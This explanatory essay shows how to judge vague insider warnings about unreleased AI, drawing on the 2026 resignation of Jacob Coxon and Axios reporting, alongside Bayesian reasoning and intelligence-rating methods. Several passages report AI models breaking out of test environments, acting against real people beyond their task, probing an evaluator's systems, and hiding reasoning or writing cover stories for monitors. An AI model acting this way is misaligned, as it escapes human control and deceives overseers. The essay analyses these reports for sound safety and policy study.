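# How to weigh unverified warnings of danger about a system that cannot yet be inspected

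## What a vague warning is and why it is hard to weigh

Someone gives a vague warning when they claim that something is dangerous but don't say what will happen, how, or what would show the claim to be wrong. A nurse gives one when she tells a doctor that a patient "isn't right" while every reading on the chart is still normal. So does a bank examiner who reports a bad feeling about a lender whose accounts add up. Such warnings are common wherever one person has close contact with a system and someone else has the power to act on it. Usually the second person settles the matter by looking, as when the doctor goes to see the patient. The warning is harder to weigh when the people who must decide cannot look, or cannot look in time.

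The best-known recent warnings of this kind came in the autumn of 2026 from staff at two American AI companies, Anthropic (the maker of Claude) and OpenAI (the maker of ChatGPT). They were about systems that hardly anyone outside the companies had used, and partly about systems that did not exist yet.

### The warnings of September and November 2026

On 8 September Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, resigned from Anthropic and gave his reasons in seven posts on the social platform X. He had spent three years on pretraining, the first stage of building a language model, mostly at OpenAI and then briefly at Anthropic. He accused both companies of "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence" (AI that surpasses people and can build its own successors) "and gambling with our lives". He wrote that the people building AI believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade, and that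 executives who sound measured in the press admit in private to being afraid. According to the fullest account, *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”* (Nolan, 2026), Coxon said that OpenAI's staff had not grasped what was at stake, while Anthropic's staff had but raced anyway because they expected any rival who got there first to be less careful. He called the safety work at both companies inadequate given the pressure on it but, as *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) points out, he did not call it fake.

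Two senior colleagues who still worked at Anthropic soon backed him in public. Evan Hubinger, who leads the company's alignment science team, which studies how to make AI systems do what people intend, wrote that Coxon was correct. He put the chance of AI killing all humans within the next decade at more than 10%, and added that Anthropic did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence and was "not clearly on track to" have one. Samuel Marks, who leads an oversight team there, stressed that he was speaking for himself. He wrote that extinction or something about as bad could come within a few years, and that more senior employees tended to be more worried. More concretely, he noted that models from several developers had recently hacked their way out of test environments and into real companies. This was already public. Huamani (2026) reports in *‘Gambling with our lives’* that both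 companies had announced such break-outs over the summer and paused some of their testing.

The companies disputed very little. *I Agree With Jacob* (paddo, 2026) reports that OpenAI declined to comment to three outlets and that Anthropic told CBS it had "some of the strongest safeguards in the industry". When CNN asked, Anthropic pointed to a second post by Hubinger. According to *‘Gambling with our lives’*, by Gold, Goillandeau and Goldman, he explained in that post that the company's own Risk Report acknowledges the concern but sees little chance that present AI could gain that kind of power. The Rundown AI's *Anthropic exit raises doubts about its safety message* says that Anthropic published the report on 14 August, using information up to 15 July, and judged the risk of catastrophe from the models it covered to be low. The reassurance was therefore about models that existed by midsummer,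 while the warning was mainly about later ones, so both could be true. Coxon thought AI was safe to use today, according to CBS News' *Ex-Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon warns AI could grow "smart enough to kill us"*. On 13 September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, went further than his press office and told CNN, "I agree with Jacob much more than I disagree with him."

The November warning came from more people, all of them anonymous. On the 24th, Mills (2026) reported in *AI employees sound alarm*, on the news site Axios, that many employees of the two companies no longer believed the strongest internal models could be released safely. Her sources made several separate claims, including that models were hard or even impossible to contain in internal tests. They also described a dispute over whether to keep future models in-house or stop training new ones. Some insiders thought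 the problems could be fixed. The story cites "more than two dozen sources familiar with the internal debates". That figure counts the people who described the dispute, some of them from outside the companies, not the employees who hold the doubts.

OpenAI's spokesperson answered that the company had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic's spokesperson said that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe", that the company might hold back even to its own disadvantage, and that it had already delayed pretraining of a recent model to improve security. Neither answer contradicts the sources or helps an outsider tell how bad the problem is.

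### Why nobody outside could check

In September, the Axios article *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* carried a note telling readers that "these vague warnings are impossible to validate or appraise". The article also said it would be reckless to ignore people who see models before the public does. It reported that the insiders feared what would follow once AI could improve itself, which they expected soon, but that nobody was warning of an imminent high-level threat.

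These warnings are hard to weigh partly because outsiders lack access to the systems. The big companies work with new models weeks before release and see early training data on later ones months ahead, so they often warn about progress that Axios' *Behind the Curtain* calls "invisible to the public and government". An outsider who tests the released model is testing a different system from the one in the warning. Government review did not solve this problem in September. The White House was moving towards a voluntary framework for examining some models before launch, but Gold and colleagues reported that it would keep the details from the public and classify many of the standards. A citizen or legislator could learn that a review had happened and still not know what it had found.

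Forlini (2026), in *An ex-Anthropic researcher claims AI could kill us all by 2030*, complains that Coxon offered no emails, no screenshots and no example of leaders overriding a specific alarm. She also cites another journalist, Ian Krietzberg, who says Coxon revealed no non-public information. The vagueness does make the warning less useful, since a regulator can do little with "too fast". It is less convincing as evidence that Coxon had nothing to reveal, because insiders can have other reasons for leaving out details. Employees may owe their company confidentiality. A precise account of how a model got out of a sealed test could help somebody repeat the trick. And some of what an experienced person notices is a pattern they cannot put into words, as with the nurse. But someone with nothing to reveal might write much the same post, so vagueness alone does little to show whether the writer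 is holding something back.

Whatever precision a warning has can also be lost when others repeat it. Hubinger wrote "more than 10%", but Gold and colleagues gave his figure as *under* 10%.

The remaining obstacle is that the feared event has never happened. A hospital can look back at a thousand patients whose nurses were worried and count how many got worse. Nobody can compile such a record for human extinction, because nobody would survive to do it. Nolan mentions a 2022 survey by the research group AI Impacts in which the typical machine learning researcher gave a 5% chance of extinction or something similarly severe, and 10% when the question was about losing control of advanced AI. These figures record researchers' opinions. The summer break-outs are real events that can be counted, but while they show directly that models get out of test environments, they give much less evidence of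 how often a break-out would lead to catastrophe.

In *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus (2026), a long-standing critic of the industry, accepts Coxon as a witness to what people at the two companies believe. He does not accept him as an authority on whether humans will die out, and notes that Coxon had not made his argument for that explicit. This distinction is sound, and it applies to the September warning. Hubinger and Marks largely settled that some senior staff hold the belief, but their agreement does less to show that it is correct. The confident claim in Marcus's title also rests on argument, with no record of past cases to support it.

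### Hits, misses, false alarms and base rates

When a record does exist, the standard way to weigh a warning uses four possible outcomes. A warning is a hit if the danger is real and a false alarm if it is not. Silence is a miss if the danger is real and correct if it is not.

Suppose there are 10,000 systems and 100 of them are dangerous. The base rate is how often comparable systems are dangerous, whether or not anyone has warned about them. Here it is 1 in 100. Suppose also that insiders warn of danger in half of the dangerous systems and a tenth of the harmless ones.

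| | Danger is real | No danger |
|---|---|---|
| Someone warns | 50 hits | 990 false alarms |
| Nobody warns | 50 misses | 8,910 correct silences |

The chance of a warning is 50% when the danger is real (the hit rate) and 10% when there is no danger (the false alarm rate). But a person who has just received a warning about a system wants to know what share of the systems with warnings are dangerous, which is 50 out of 1,040, or about 5%.

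Bayes' rule gets there without the table. It is easiest to use with odds, the chance that something is so divided by the chance that it is not:

odds of danger after the warning = odds before × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is the hit rate divided by the false alarm rate, here 50% ÷ 10% = 5. A base rate of 1 in 100 means odds of 1 to 99. Multiplying by 5 gives odds of 5 to 99, which is 5 out of 104, or again about 5%. The rule follows from how the table is built. The share of all systems that are dangerous and draw a warning is the base rate times the hit rate. The share that are harmless and draw a warning is one minus the base rate, times the false alarm rate. Dividing the first share by the second gives the original odds times the likelihood ratio.

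People tend to find the result too low. The warning made danger nearly five times as likely, yet about nineteen in twenty such warnings are false alarms, because harmless systems are so much more common than dangerous ones. With the same likelihood ratio of 5, the probability of danger is 36% if the base rate is 1 in 10, and 0.5% if it is 1 in 1,000. Two readers who agree about how trustworthy a witness is can therefore reach probabilities that differ by a factor of about seventy if they start from different base rates.

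The strength of a warning as evidence depends only on the ratio of the two rates. If staff were far more reticent and warned about only 5% of dangerous systems and 1% of harmless ones, a warning would be equally strong evidence of danger, but silence would be weaker evidence of safety. In the table, a system that nobody warns about has a 0.6% chance of being dangerous, a little over half the base rate. With the more reticent staff, that chance would be almost 1%, so hearing nothing would be hardly any comfort.

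Applying this to the autumn warnings is difficult from the start because someone has to choose the comparable cases. If the danger is extinction and the cases are all the AI models released so far, the count is zero, which is little help in judging models unlike any of those. If the danger is that a model will break out of its test environment, there are incidents to count, so a base rate is at least conceivable. Hubinger's 10% can't serve as the missing base rate. paddo calls it a prior, a figure held before the evidence comes in, but Hubinger gave it after years of work on the problem and with a view from inside the company. Using it as the base rate and then raising it because Hubinger issued a warning would count what he knows twice.

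### Risk and deep uncertainty

A roulette player faces risk, meaning that the possible outcomes and their probabilities are known. An insurer covering house fires is in nearly the same position because it has long records. Under deep uncertainty, the parties do not know, or cannot agree on, the probabilities or even the possible outcomes. Warnings about unreleased AI are much closer to deep uncertainty, although stating them as percentages makes them look like calculations of risk. According to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment*, a 10% chance of doom can be "shorthand for enormous uncertainty about unprecedented technology" inside an AI company. The same article lists the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton's 10% to 20% for extinction, Elon Musk's figure of up to 20%, and Amodei's 25% for things going "really, really badly". These are not estimates of the same outcome. Applying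 Bayes' rule to any of them gives a precise-looking answer that is no more reliable than the original number. The rule is still useful because anyone who applies it has to state a base rate and a likelihood ratio, which other people can then challenge.

### How likely, and what to do about it

How probable the danger is and what anyone should do at that probability are separate questions, but the September debate repeatedly confused them. Coxon and Amodei largely agreed on the probability but disagreed about the response. Coxon wrote that the remedy might require a temporary ban on improving what models can do, while Amodei, in an essay of 12 September, argued for a slower pace that "does not mean halting model training or technical progress". Amodei's first practical proposal was to give outside evaluators the same access as employees. *Dario Is Right* (Grech, 2026) records that OpenAI's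 chief executive, Sam Altman, endorsed that idea within hours. President Trump rejected the plan, calling its premise a "sick conspiracy", which is a claim about the probability. He also objected that pacing would give China an advantage, which is a claim about the consequences of acting and would need an answer even if the warnings were entirely true.

The comparison with air travel, which Axios used to explain the public's alarm, mixes up the two questions in the same way. Almost nobody would board a plane with a one-in-ten chance of crashing, but that is partly because passengers give up very little by staying off a flight. Stopping the training of new models would be a much bigger sacrifice than missing a flight, while letting an evaluator examine a model would be a much smaller one than stopping. A 10% risk could therefore justify the evaluation without settling whether to ban training.

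Even the 5% probability of danger in the worked example can support a precaution. A judge who thinks the system is probably not dangerous might well agree to hold it back for two weeks while someone examines it, if the possible harm were grave enough.

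## Turning a sense of danger into claims that can be checked

Nobody can estimate a hit rate before deciding what counts as a hit. "These models are too dangerous to release" could mean that a model helps amateurs build weapons, that it breaks into other companies' computers, or that nobody can switch it off. Each danger has its own base rate, so it helps to first break the warning into claims that somebody could in principle check. Intelligence agencies have long practice at this, because they depend on reports from people they can't fully trust about places they can't visit. Their methods fit into four steps, which work best in conversation with the person who gave the warning, though someone who has only a news story can do a rougher version.

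### What the person saw, concluded and felt

The first step is to separate observations from conclusions. In his 1964 essay *Words of Estimative Probability*, the CIA analyst Sherman Kent describes an officer's briefing on aerial photographs. The officer first reports a new airfield with a 10,000-foot runway, which is close to plain fact because the camera recorded it. He then calls the airfield "almost certainly" military. He infers this from the aircraft and buildings in the picture, and Kent puts the probability at about 90%. Finally, the officer suggests that the other country will probably extend the runways and make the field part of its network of strategic bases. He has almost no evidence for this, and there may be none to find, because the other government may not have decided yet.

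In a briefing, all of this comes from the same confident officer, so a listener can easily treat the photograph as evidence for the forecast. The September warnings carried a similar risk because they combined break-outs that had happened that summer with a forecast of human extinction by the end of the decade. A reader could verify the break-outs without learning whether the forecast was sound.

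The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI) oversees the American intelligence agencies. Its directive *Analytic Standards* (2015), better known as ICD 203, now requires analysts to distinguish the underlying information from their assumptions and judgments, and to explain how a judgment would be affected if an assumption proved wrong.

Feelings should be recorded separately. A doctor should record a nurse's unease as unease, rather than discard it or list it as a symptom, and can note when it began and what the nurse was looking at. The record should also identify whose feeling it is. Kent complains that writers who say something "appears" or "seems" to be so have become "everybody or nobody at all", and "insiders fear" likewise doesn't identify who is afraid.

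### What they expect to see, and by when

The next step is to ask what the person would expect to see if they were right, by what date, and what would change their mind. Two warnings from before the 2008 financial crisis show why this helps. According to MIT Sloan Management Review's *How to Make Sense of Weak Signals*, the investor Warren Buffett predicted in 2003 that complex derivatives would multiply until "some event makes their toxicity clear". In July 2006 Goldman Sachs's chief US economist warned that American house prices might fall in 2007, for the first time on record. Both men were right, but only the economist named a quantity and a year, so anyone could check his warning against the price data, although he said only that prices "may" fall.

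Coxon's warning has a date, the end of the decade, but that doesn't help anyone who must decide before then. It would be better to ask him what outsiders should be able to see by next spring if companies are losing control of their models.

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, did something like this in 2026. *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?*, which AISI published in May, drew on 25 expert interviews to describe how people could lose the ability to audit and monitor AI. AISI then tracked the properties that make monitoring possible as it tested new models before release. In December, AISI researchers Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) reported in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* that many of those properties were weakening, some faster than they had anticipated. These measurements came about seven months after the report on the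 experts' concerns, and they could have shown that the properties were not weakening.

It is harder to establish what would change an insider's mind when they fear that a system conceals things, because a model that hides its reasoning well looks from the outside just like one with nothing to hide. If the insider counts bad behaviour as proof of danger and good behaviour as proof of concealment, no observation can count against the warning. One alternative is to tell a model to hide something specific and count how often the monitors catch it. This doesn't show what the model would do unprompted, but it can prove wrong an insider's prediction that the monitors will miss the concealment.

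### Rating the source and the content separately

British naval intelligence developed the Admiralty code during the Second World War, and NATO still uses it. An analyst gives each report a letter for the source and a number for the content.

| Source | Content |
|---|---|
| A: completely reliable | 1: confirmed by other sources |
| B: usually reliable | 2: probably true |
| C: fairly reliable | 3: possibly true |
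| D: not usually reliable | 4: doubtful |
| E: unreliable | 5: improbable |
| F: reliability cannot be judged | 6: truth cannot be judged |

An unlikely rumour from a trusted agent might get an A5, and a habitual liar's story that several other people confirm might get an E1. Rating the source and the story separately should stop people from accepting a weak story because they trust the source, or rejecting a true one because they don't.

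An F means that the source has no record to judge by, so it isn't a mark of suspicion. For readers, all the anonymous employees in the November Axios story are Fs, though the reporter may know enough to rate them higher. Coxon is technically an F too. His three years at the two companies gave him access, but reliability in this code depends on how often someone's past reports proved accurate, and outsiders have no such record for him. ODNI also has analysts describe a source's access, expertise, motivation and possible bias, which is more useful than a single letter for judging a first-time witness.

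The code works less well in practice than in theory. *The effect of source reliability and information credibility* (Kelly, Budescu and colleagues, 2025) reviews earlier research on how people use it. Those who assign the codes mostly stick to matching pairs such as B2 and C3, which suggests that they let the source's reputation determine their rating of the content. People who receive the codes also have trouble with them. When US Army captains used them in two different tasks in a 1975 study, about a third of their answers did not clearly agree between the two. Analysts in a later study were least consistent when the letter and the number pointed in opposite directions. That is a serious weakness, because the code exists to handle those cases. It would probably help if someone rated the content before learning who supplied it, and if each rating came with a sentence of reasons.

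### Probability and confidence

In March 1951 the board on which Kent sat judged a Soviet-bloc attack on Yugoslavia that year to be a "serious possibility". A few days later a State Department official asked him what odds that meant. Kent's answer, about 65 to 35 in favour of an attack, jolted the official, who had assumed much lower odds. Kent then asked the other board members, who had all approved the phrase, and their figures ran from 20% to 80%. In *The Definition of Some Estimative Expressions*, Wark surveyed intelligence readers and writers and found that they generally agreed about "probable" and its near equivalents but disagreed widely about other expressions.

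Kent tied a few phrases to numbers, so that "probable" meant about 75%, give or take 12 points. He wanted to keep "possible" for important things whose odds nobody could estimate, and he banned modifiers in front of it. Colleagues he called the "poets" objected that the numbers gave language a bogus precision. ODNI has since adopted seven bands, from "almost no chance" (1–5%) to "almost certain" (95–99%).

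Fixed phrases for probability can make a grave danger sound like nothing to worry about. On ODNI's scale, a 10% chance of human extinction is "very unlikely". Kent noticed the same problem with a 30% chance of something important. "Improbable" was the correct word, but it would sound more dismissive than the writer intended. For grave dangers it is better to give a number, as Hubinger did with "more than 10%", and preferably an upper limit too, which that estimate lacks.

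Confidence is separate from probability. Suppose two engineers each put the chance that a model will break out of its test environment at 10%, but one has watched 500 test runs and the other has only heard a story. One new test result should change the second engineer's estimate much more than the first's, so anyone deciding whether to pay for more tests needs to know what each estimate is based on. ODNI therefore wants analysts to record both a confidence level and a probability, but forbids them to put the two in the same sentence. According to research from NIU, the US National Intelligence University, sentences that combined them had confused senior readers.

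Kelly and colleagues object that probability and confidence are not independent. Someone who gives an event a 99% chance has left almost no room for error, so "99%, with low confidence" makes little sense. The objection is good but weaker for probabilities near the middle of the scale. A practical compromise is to write down the probability, the evidence for it, and how far a week of further testing might shift it. The second engineer could say 10%, based on one story, and expect the figure to end up anywhere between 1% and 40%.

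### How much anyone knows about the threat

Once these steps are done, it is easier to see how much knowledge a warning contains. The management scholar Igor Ansoff (1975), in *Managing Strategic Surprise by Response to Weak Signals*, was writing just after the Arab oil embargo had caught many companies unprepared. People had blamed earlier surprises on a lack of modern forecasting and planning systems, but most of the firms that the oil crisis caught had such systems. He concluded that firms should begin to respond while their knowledge was still poor. Mankelwicz and Kitahara, in *Numbers, quantification, and the amplification of weak strategic signals*, summarise his five levels of knowledge:

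1. Managers sense a threat or an opportunity.
2. They know what is causing it.
3. They know, at least roughly, what the effects will be, how large and when.
4. They know some concrete ways to respond, and may have started.
5. They know the outcome or can reasonably forecast it.

Ansoff called levels one and two weak signals. At these levels, he mainly recommended that a firm start gathering information earlier than it otherwise would, both about the outside world and about its own weak points. A firm can also make itself more flexible while the threat is still indistinct, because flexibility helps against many different threats. Measures aimed at a particular threat make more sense from level three onwards, when managers know what they are responding to, and a full plan has to wait until they can forecast results. As Mankelwicz and Kitahara read him, Ansoff complained more about managers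 searching too little and too late than about their missing weak signals.

Coxon's warning is at about level two. He named a cause, the race to build AI that improves itself, but not how the harm would come about or how big the first sign of it would be. He also proposed a remedy, a possible temporary ban, which belongs to level four. So people don't always learn about a threat in Ansoff's order, and can think of a way to stop it before they can describe what it would do. Holopainen and Toivonen also argue, in *Weak signals*, that the idea originally lacked an accurate definition. The scale is still a useful guide to what to ask next, which for Coxon's warning is how the harm would come about.

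### The November report, claim by claim

The November Axios story suits this approach because it mixes several kinds of claim. Its main claim, that the strongest internal models can't be released safely, is a conclusion that depends on a standard of safety nobody in the story states. Three others are easier to define precisely.

| Claim | A version that someone could check | Rating for an outsider |
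|---|---|---|
| Models are hard to contain in tests | Model X got past barrier Y in so many of so many runs | F2 for "hard", F6 for "impossible" |
| Models hide their reasoning | In so many cases, without instruction, the written reasoning was false | F3 |
| Executives are out of touch | Staff advised a delay on a given date and a named executive refused | F6 |

Mills wrote that the models were "difficult, if not impossible, to contain or control in internal tests". This makes two claims, that containment is difficult and that it may be impossible, and the first has good public support. The companies announced break-outs over the summer, and the UK institute had one too. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) describes a cyber test in which AI agents took sustained action against real people, well beyond their task, and calls it one of several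 such incidents across the sector. In another case, AISI had mistakenly set up a test that was impossible to solve. The model ran code on an outside service to try to get into the institute's own systems, which set off a security alert but did no damage.

These incidents are weaker evidence for "impossible". In the test that affected real people, the institute had deliberately given the agents internet access, so they didn't have to escape a sealed environment. Afterwards it tightened that access and added live monitoring, and by 1 October it had resumed most of its testing. That doesn't show that the new controls would contain a stronger model. To judge that, an outsider would need to know which barriers the companies' internal models got past, whether the repairs worked, and how many runs there were, since three escapes in ten runs would be far more alarming than three in a hundred thousand.

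Many models write out their reasoning before they act, and a monitor, often another AI model, can read it for signs of trouble. Mills's sources said that the most advanced internal models sometimes hid their reasoning entirely or wrote a "cover story" to satisfy the monitor. Public research supports the general trend toward models that are harder to monitor. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), the institute's own summary of its December findings, presents oversight as more important than ever because nobody has solved alignment. In *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026), OpenAI's Pachocki and fourteen co-authors examined two indirect measures: how well models reason without writing anything down, and how well they can control what they do write. The team called the measures imperfect but expected models' written reasoning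 to become harder to monitor as the models grew more intelligent.

Both measures concern what a model can do, but the sources in November were describing things models had done, apparently for a purpose. 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news account of the UK report, notes that the institute's finding about leaving things out of written reasoning came from tests in which researchers told the models to do so. The institute had no figures for how often this happens in ordinary use, and it still considered monitoring useful. Missing reasoning can also be innocent, since a model that can solve a problem in one step doesn't need to write out ten. A cover story would be more serious because the written reasoning would be false. To establish that a model had produced one, an outsider would have to see actual examples and learn how the researchers knew what had really produced the answer.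 If the researchers did catch models doing this, some check was working on those occasions, but that doesn't show how many cases it missed.

Several employees also told Mills that executives had lost touch with how severe the risks were. This claim is mostly a feeling, and the public record contains little that could settle it. Mills quotes Altman calling his chief scientist's proposal for limits on AI development the most important thing OpenAI had published in a while, and Amodei had already said he largely agreed with Coxon. But a chief executive can say such things in public and still dismiss a particular test result. The insiders don't obviously agree with one another either. In September Coxon said that executives were privately afraid, which is hard to reconcile with their being out of touch, unless the two warnings are about different executives, or about people who fear AI in general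 but don't follow the latest tests. One documented case of an executive overruling a safety recommendation would be stronger evidence than a dozen more employees reporting the same impression, although the people who could supply it may fear retaliation.

### Acting on a warning that has no details

Forlini argues in Fortune that warnings like Coxon's give the public and regulators nothing to act on. Coxon named no project to shut down, no leader who should resign and no law to pass. Forlini quotes the journalist Taylor Lorenz, who expected such generalities to frighten people and lead to "terrible policy". Forlini writes that some change might already have followed if Coxon had been more specific.

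She is right about the actions she lists, and a law drafted in response to "too fast" could easily restrict the wrong thing. But a warning at Ansoff's first or second level can still justify a search for information. An inspector doesn't need to know which test went wrong before asking to see all the tests from the past six months, and later precautions can depend on what the inspector finds. Details don't guarantee a response either. In 2001 Edward Gramlich, a governor of the US Federal Reserve, warned about a new breed of lenders who were luring people with poor credit into mortgages they couldn't afford. He had identified the product, the seller and the victim, but the big financial firms largely ignored the signals, according to the MIT Sloan Management Review article. The article's examples all involve people who turned out to be right, so they can't show how often such warnings are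 correct, but they do show that a true warning can be ignored even when it is specific.

A true warning can also be vague because of confidentiality or, as with the nurse, tacit knowledge that a person can't put into words. Someone bound by a confidentiality agreement may be able to give the details to an examiner who has the legal right to hear them, even if the public never does. Someone with tacit knowledge has no details to give, but can often still compare cases. An engineer who can't say why a model worries her may be able to rank ten models from most to least worrying, and testers who haven't seen her ranking can then check whether the models at the top behave worse. Forlini grants that a post with few details may make it easier for other researchers to speak up, because they won't feel that they must prove everything first.

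Asking for more detail also has a drawback, because detail makes a story more convincing but less probable. A story can never be more probable than any one of its parts. Suppose an insider warns that a company's model will break out of its test environment within a year, and this claim has a 40% chance of being true. The insider then adds that the model will do it with an engineer's stolen password and copy itself to a rented server. If half of all break-outs would involve a stolen password, and a quarter of those would end with a copy on a rented server, the full story has a chance of 40% × ½ × ¼, or 5%. Yet many people would find the longer version more believable because they can picture it, a mistake psychologists call the conjunction fallacy.

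Conversely, a company that refutes an insider's most vivid scenario may have done very little about the danger. If engineers prove that the rented-server story can't happen, they remove only 5 of the original 40 percentage points. The chance of a break-out is then 35 out of the remaining 95, or about 37%.

It matters which details one asks an insider for, because an investigator can look up details about the past, such as the date of a test, the log file and the names of the people in the room. Details about how a future disaster will unfold mostly help the listener imagine it, and an insider pressed for them may invent a story to support a worry that was reasonable without one.

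## Estimating how much a warning is worth as evidence

Once an investigator has split a warning into separate claims, each claim needs a probability. Bayes' rule requires a base rate and a likelihood ratio, and both are hard to find for a new kind of danger. Looking up how often past warnings came true would be quicker. If three in ten did, a listener could give the next one a 30% chance. This figure would replace both the base rate and the likelihood ratio, because it describes cases in which somebody has already given a warning. Multiplying it by a likelihood ratio would count the warning twice.

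Researchers have tried to compile this kind of record for health and environmental scares, and their main difficulty has been deciding which cases to include.

### Eighty-eight alleged false alarms

Under the precautionary principle, governments may restrict suspected hazards before anyone has proved they cause harm. Critics argue that regulators who follow it will spend much of their time on dangers that don't exist. To find out how often this had happened, Hansen, Krayer von Krauss and Tickner (2007), in *Categorizing Mistaken False Positives in Regulation of Human and Environmental Health*, collected 88 cases that somebody had described as an overreaction. They searched for terms such as "health scares" and "over-regulation" and interviewed experts, but most of the cases came from a few publications.

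They then compared each case with current science, starting with reviews by international bodies such as the World Health Organization. Four of the 88 cases counted as false alarms, which required that a regulator had acted on the suspicion and that later evidence gave at least 67% confidence that the suspected danger was absent.

In 2013, Hansen and Tickner updated the work for the European Environment Agency in *The precautionary principle and false alarms* and gave a verdict on every case. The totals were as follows:

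| Verdict | Cases | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence still uncertain or disputed | 32 | Mobile phones and brain cancer |
| Real risk | 28 | Acid rain |
| Alarm on which no regulator acted | 11 | The MMR vaccine and autism |
| Critics considered only one of several risks | 7 | Nuclear power |
| Removing the risk could create another | 6 | Nitrites in cured meat |
| Genuine regulatory false alarm | 4 | Saccharin |

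The actual false alarms led to warning labels on saccharin, the American swine flu vaccinations of 1976, a long reluctance to approve food irradiation, and a decision in 1971 to plant extra maize in case a crop disease returned. Other alleged false alarms turned out to be real risks, including global warming and the destruction of the ozone layer.

The swine flu case also shows how a base rate can mislead. In January 1976 twelve soldiers at Fort Dix in New Jersey fell ill with a new strain that resembled the flu of 1918, and one of them died. As far as officials knew, every new strain had caused a major epidemic. This base rate of 100% came from only a few cases, all of them strains that somebody had noticed. A strain that died out in one barracks might never have reached a laboratory. President Ford decided to vaccinate the whole population, and about 40 million people had the injection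 before doctors linked it to a rare nerve disease and the programme stopped. Although the epidemic never came, Hansen and Tickner don't consider the decision obviously wrong, since much of the science of the time suggested that the virus could return.

The risk analyst Louis Anthony Cox thought counting false alarms was an excellent idea but objected to how Hansen and colleagues had done it. In *Regulatory False Positives* (2007), he accused them of calling risks "real" when nobody had demonstrated any harm. He said they took regulators' deliberately pessimistic assumptions for true values, treated ambiguous statistical associations as known causes, and counted the mere assumption that children were swallowing contaminated soil as evidence that the danger from dioxin was real. A danger that doesn't exist can pass as real by these criteria, which would be another explanation for their finding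 so few false alarms.

Cox has a point, because calling a case a false alarm required 67% confidence that there was no harm, while calling it a real risk required only evidence of a hazard and of people or wildlife exposed to it. Hansen and Tickner concede that other researchers might sort some cases differently, but they remain confident that few of the 88 were genuine false alarms. Whether they are right depends heavily on the 32 undecided cases. If all of them were harmless, and regulators had acted in every one, false alarms would rise from 4 to 36, or from 5% of the list to 41%.

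Even if we judged all of these 88 cases correctly, we would not know what share of all warnings are true. Cases got onto the list because somebody had complained that the alarm was false, so the list omits true warnings that nobody disputed and false ones that everybody forgot. These two omissions bias the result in opposite directions, and nobody knows which is larger. The list also can't support Hansen and Tickner's broader claim that false alarms are rare compared with dangers that regulators missed, because the missed dangers come from a separate collection.

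The definition also leaves out cases that matter to anyone judging a warning. The claim that the MMR vaccine causes autism was a false alarm in the ordinary sense, but the definition excludes it because no regulator restricted the vaccine. It would also have excluded Coxon's warning if the warning had proved baseless and no government had acted on it.

### Collections of ignored warnings

Other writers have collected warnings that people ignored, which creates the opposite problem. The European Environment Agency published a first volume of case studies in 2001, and in every case someone had given a warning and nobody took preventive action. The editors asked industry representatives for examples of needless precaution but received none they considered suitable.

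Roberta Wohlstetter's *Pearl Harbor: Warning and Decision* (1962) explains why a true warning looks clearer afterwards. In the autumn of 1941, American codebreakers read a Japanese message asking exactly where ships were lying in Pearl Harbor. It stood out less at the time because Japanese agents were also reporting on ships in other ports, and many other signs pointed to an attack on South-East Asia or the Soviet Union. Wohlstetter called the relevant messages signals and the rest noise, and argued that analysts had trouble telling them apart until the attack showed them what to look for. A historian who collects only the signals can't work out a false alarm rate, because that depends on the alarming messages that led to nothing.

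*Warnings* (2017), by the former White House counterterrorism official Richard Clarke and R. P. Eddy, describes experts who foresaw disasters but failed to persuade anyone. Ivor van Heerden, for example, warned that a hurricane could flood New Orleans, and Harry Markopolos told regulators that the financier Bernard Madoff was running a fraud. Clarke and Eddy look for features these cases share, such as a real expert who argued from data and a disaster unlike any before it, and then look for the same features in people who are warning about future dangers, including AI. These features may help in deciding whom to hear out, but successful warnings alone can't show that they separate true warnings from false ones. If 80% of the experts who were right argued from data, and so did 80% of the experts who were wrong, then arguing from data has a likelihood ratio of 1 and should not change our estimate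 of whether a warning is true.

A better method is to choose a sample of warnings first and then check how they turned out. Resources for the Future's *True Warnings and False Alarms* describes a book in which Allan Mazur of Syracuse University does roughly this. He took 31 public controversies from 1948 to 1971 that an earlier researcher had selected, and judged them a generation later, when science had settled many of them. The sample is small and omits warnings that never became controversies, but it can include both true warnings and false alarms. An AI company could do better by using its own files to list every safety concern staff raised in a given year, before checking what became of them, and then counting how many were justified.

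### Gut feelings that researchers have measured

Medicine has some of the most complete records of vague warnings, because doctors and nurses see thousands of patients and the outcome is often clear within days. In the studies below, researchers recorded people's worry before anyone knew the outcome. They also tracked the patients nobody worried about, so we can calculate both a hit rate and a false alarm rate.

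The best-known result comes from Flanders, where family doctors and community paediatricians saw 3,890 children with acute illnesses in 2004. At the end of each consultation, the doctors recorded whether the history and examination suggested something serious, and whether they had a gut feeling that something was wrong, even if they couldn't say why. *Clinicians' gut feeling about serious infections in children* (Van den Bruel, Thompson and colleagues, 2012) compared these notes with hospital records.

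The examination was reassuring for 3,369 of the children, but six of them later went into hospital with a serious infection. The doctors had a gut feeling about two of those six and about 44 children who had no serious infection. Their gut feelings therefore had a hit rate of 33%, a false alarm rate of 1.3% and a likelihood ratio of about 25. The chance of serious infection was 0.2% among all the children with a reassuring examination, and about 4% among those who also gave the doctor a gut feeling. Acting on every gut feeling could have caught two of the six infections, but would also have meant 44 false alarms.

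These figures depend on only two sick children, so the 95% confidence interval for the likelihood ratio runs from 7.9 to 82. If the doctors had missed one of the two, the ratio would have been about 13. One of the strongest triggers for the doctors' feelings was a parent's concern that this illness was different from the child's earlier ones, so in some cases the doctor was probably passing on the parent's warning.

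English doctors and nurses did much worse in a larger study. In *What gives rise to clinician gut feeling, its influence on management decisions*, Turnbull, Lucas and colleagues (2018) followed 8,394 children with coughs and respiratory infections. The clinicians reported a gut feeling in 20% of cases, compared with about 3% in Flanders. Of the 1,706 children they felt uneasy about, 30 went into hospital within a month, as did 48 of the 6,671 others, which gives a likelihood ratio of about 1.9. Once Turnbull and colleagues allowed for wheezing and other recorded signs, the gut feeling no longer predicted admission.

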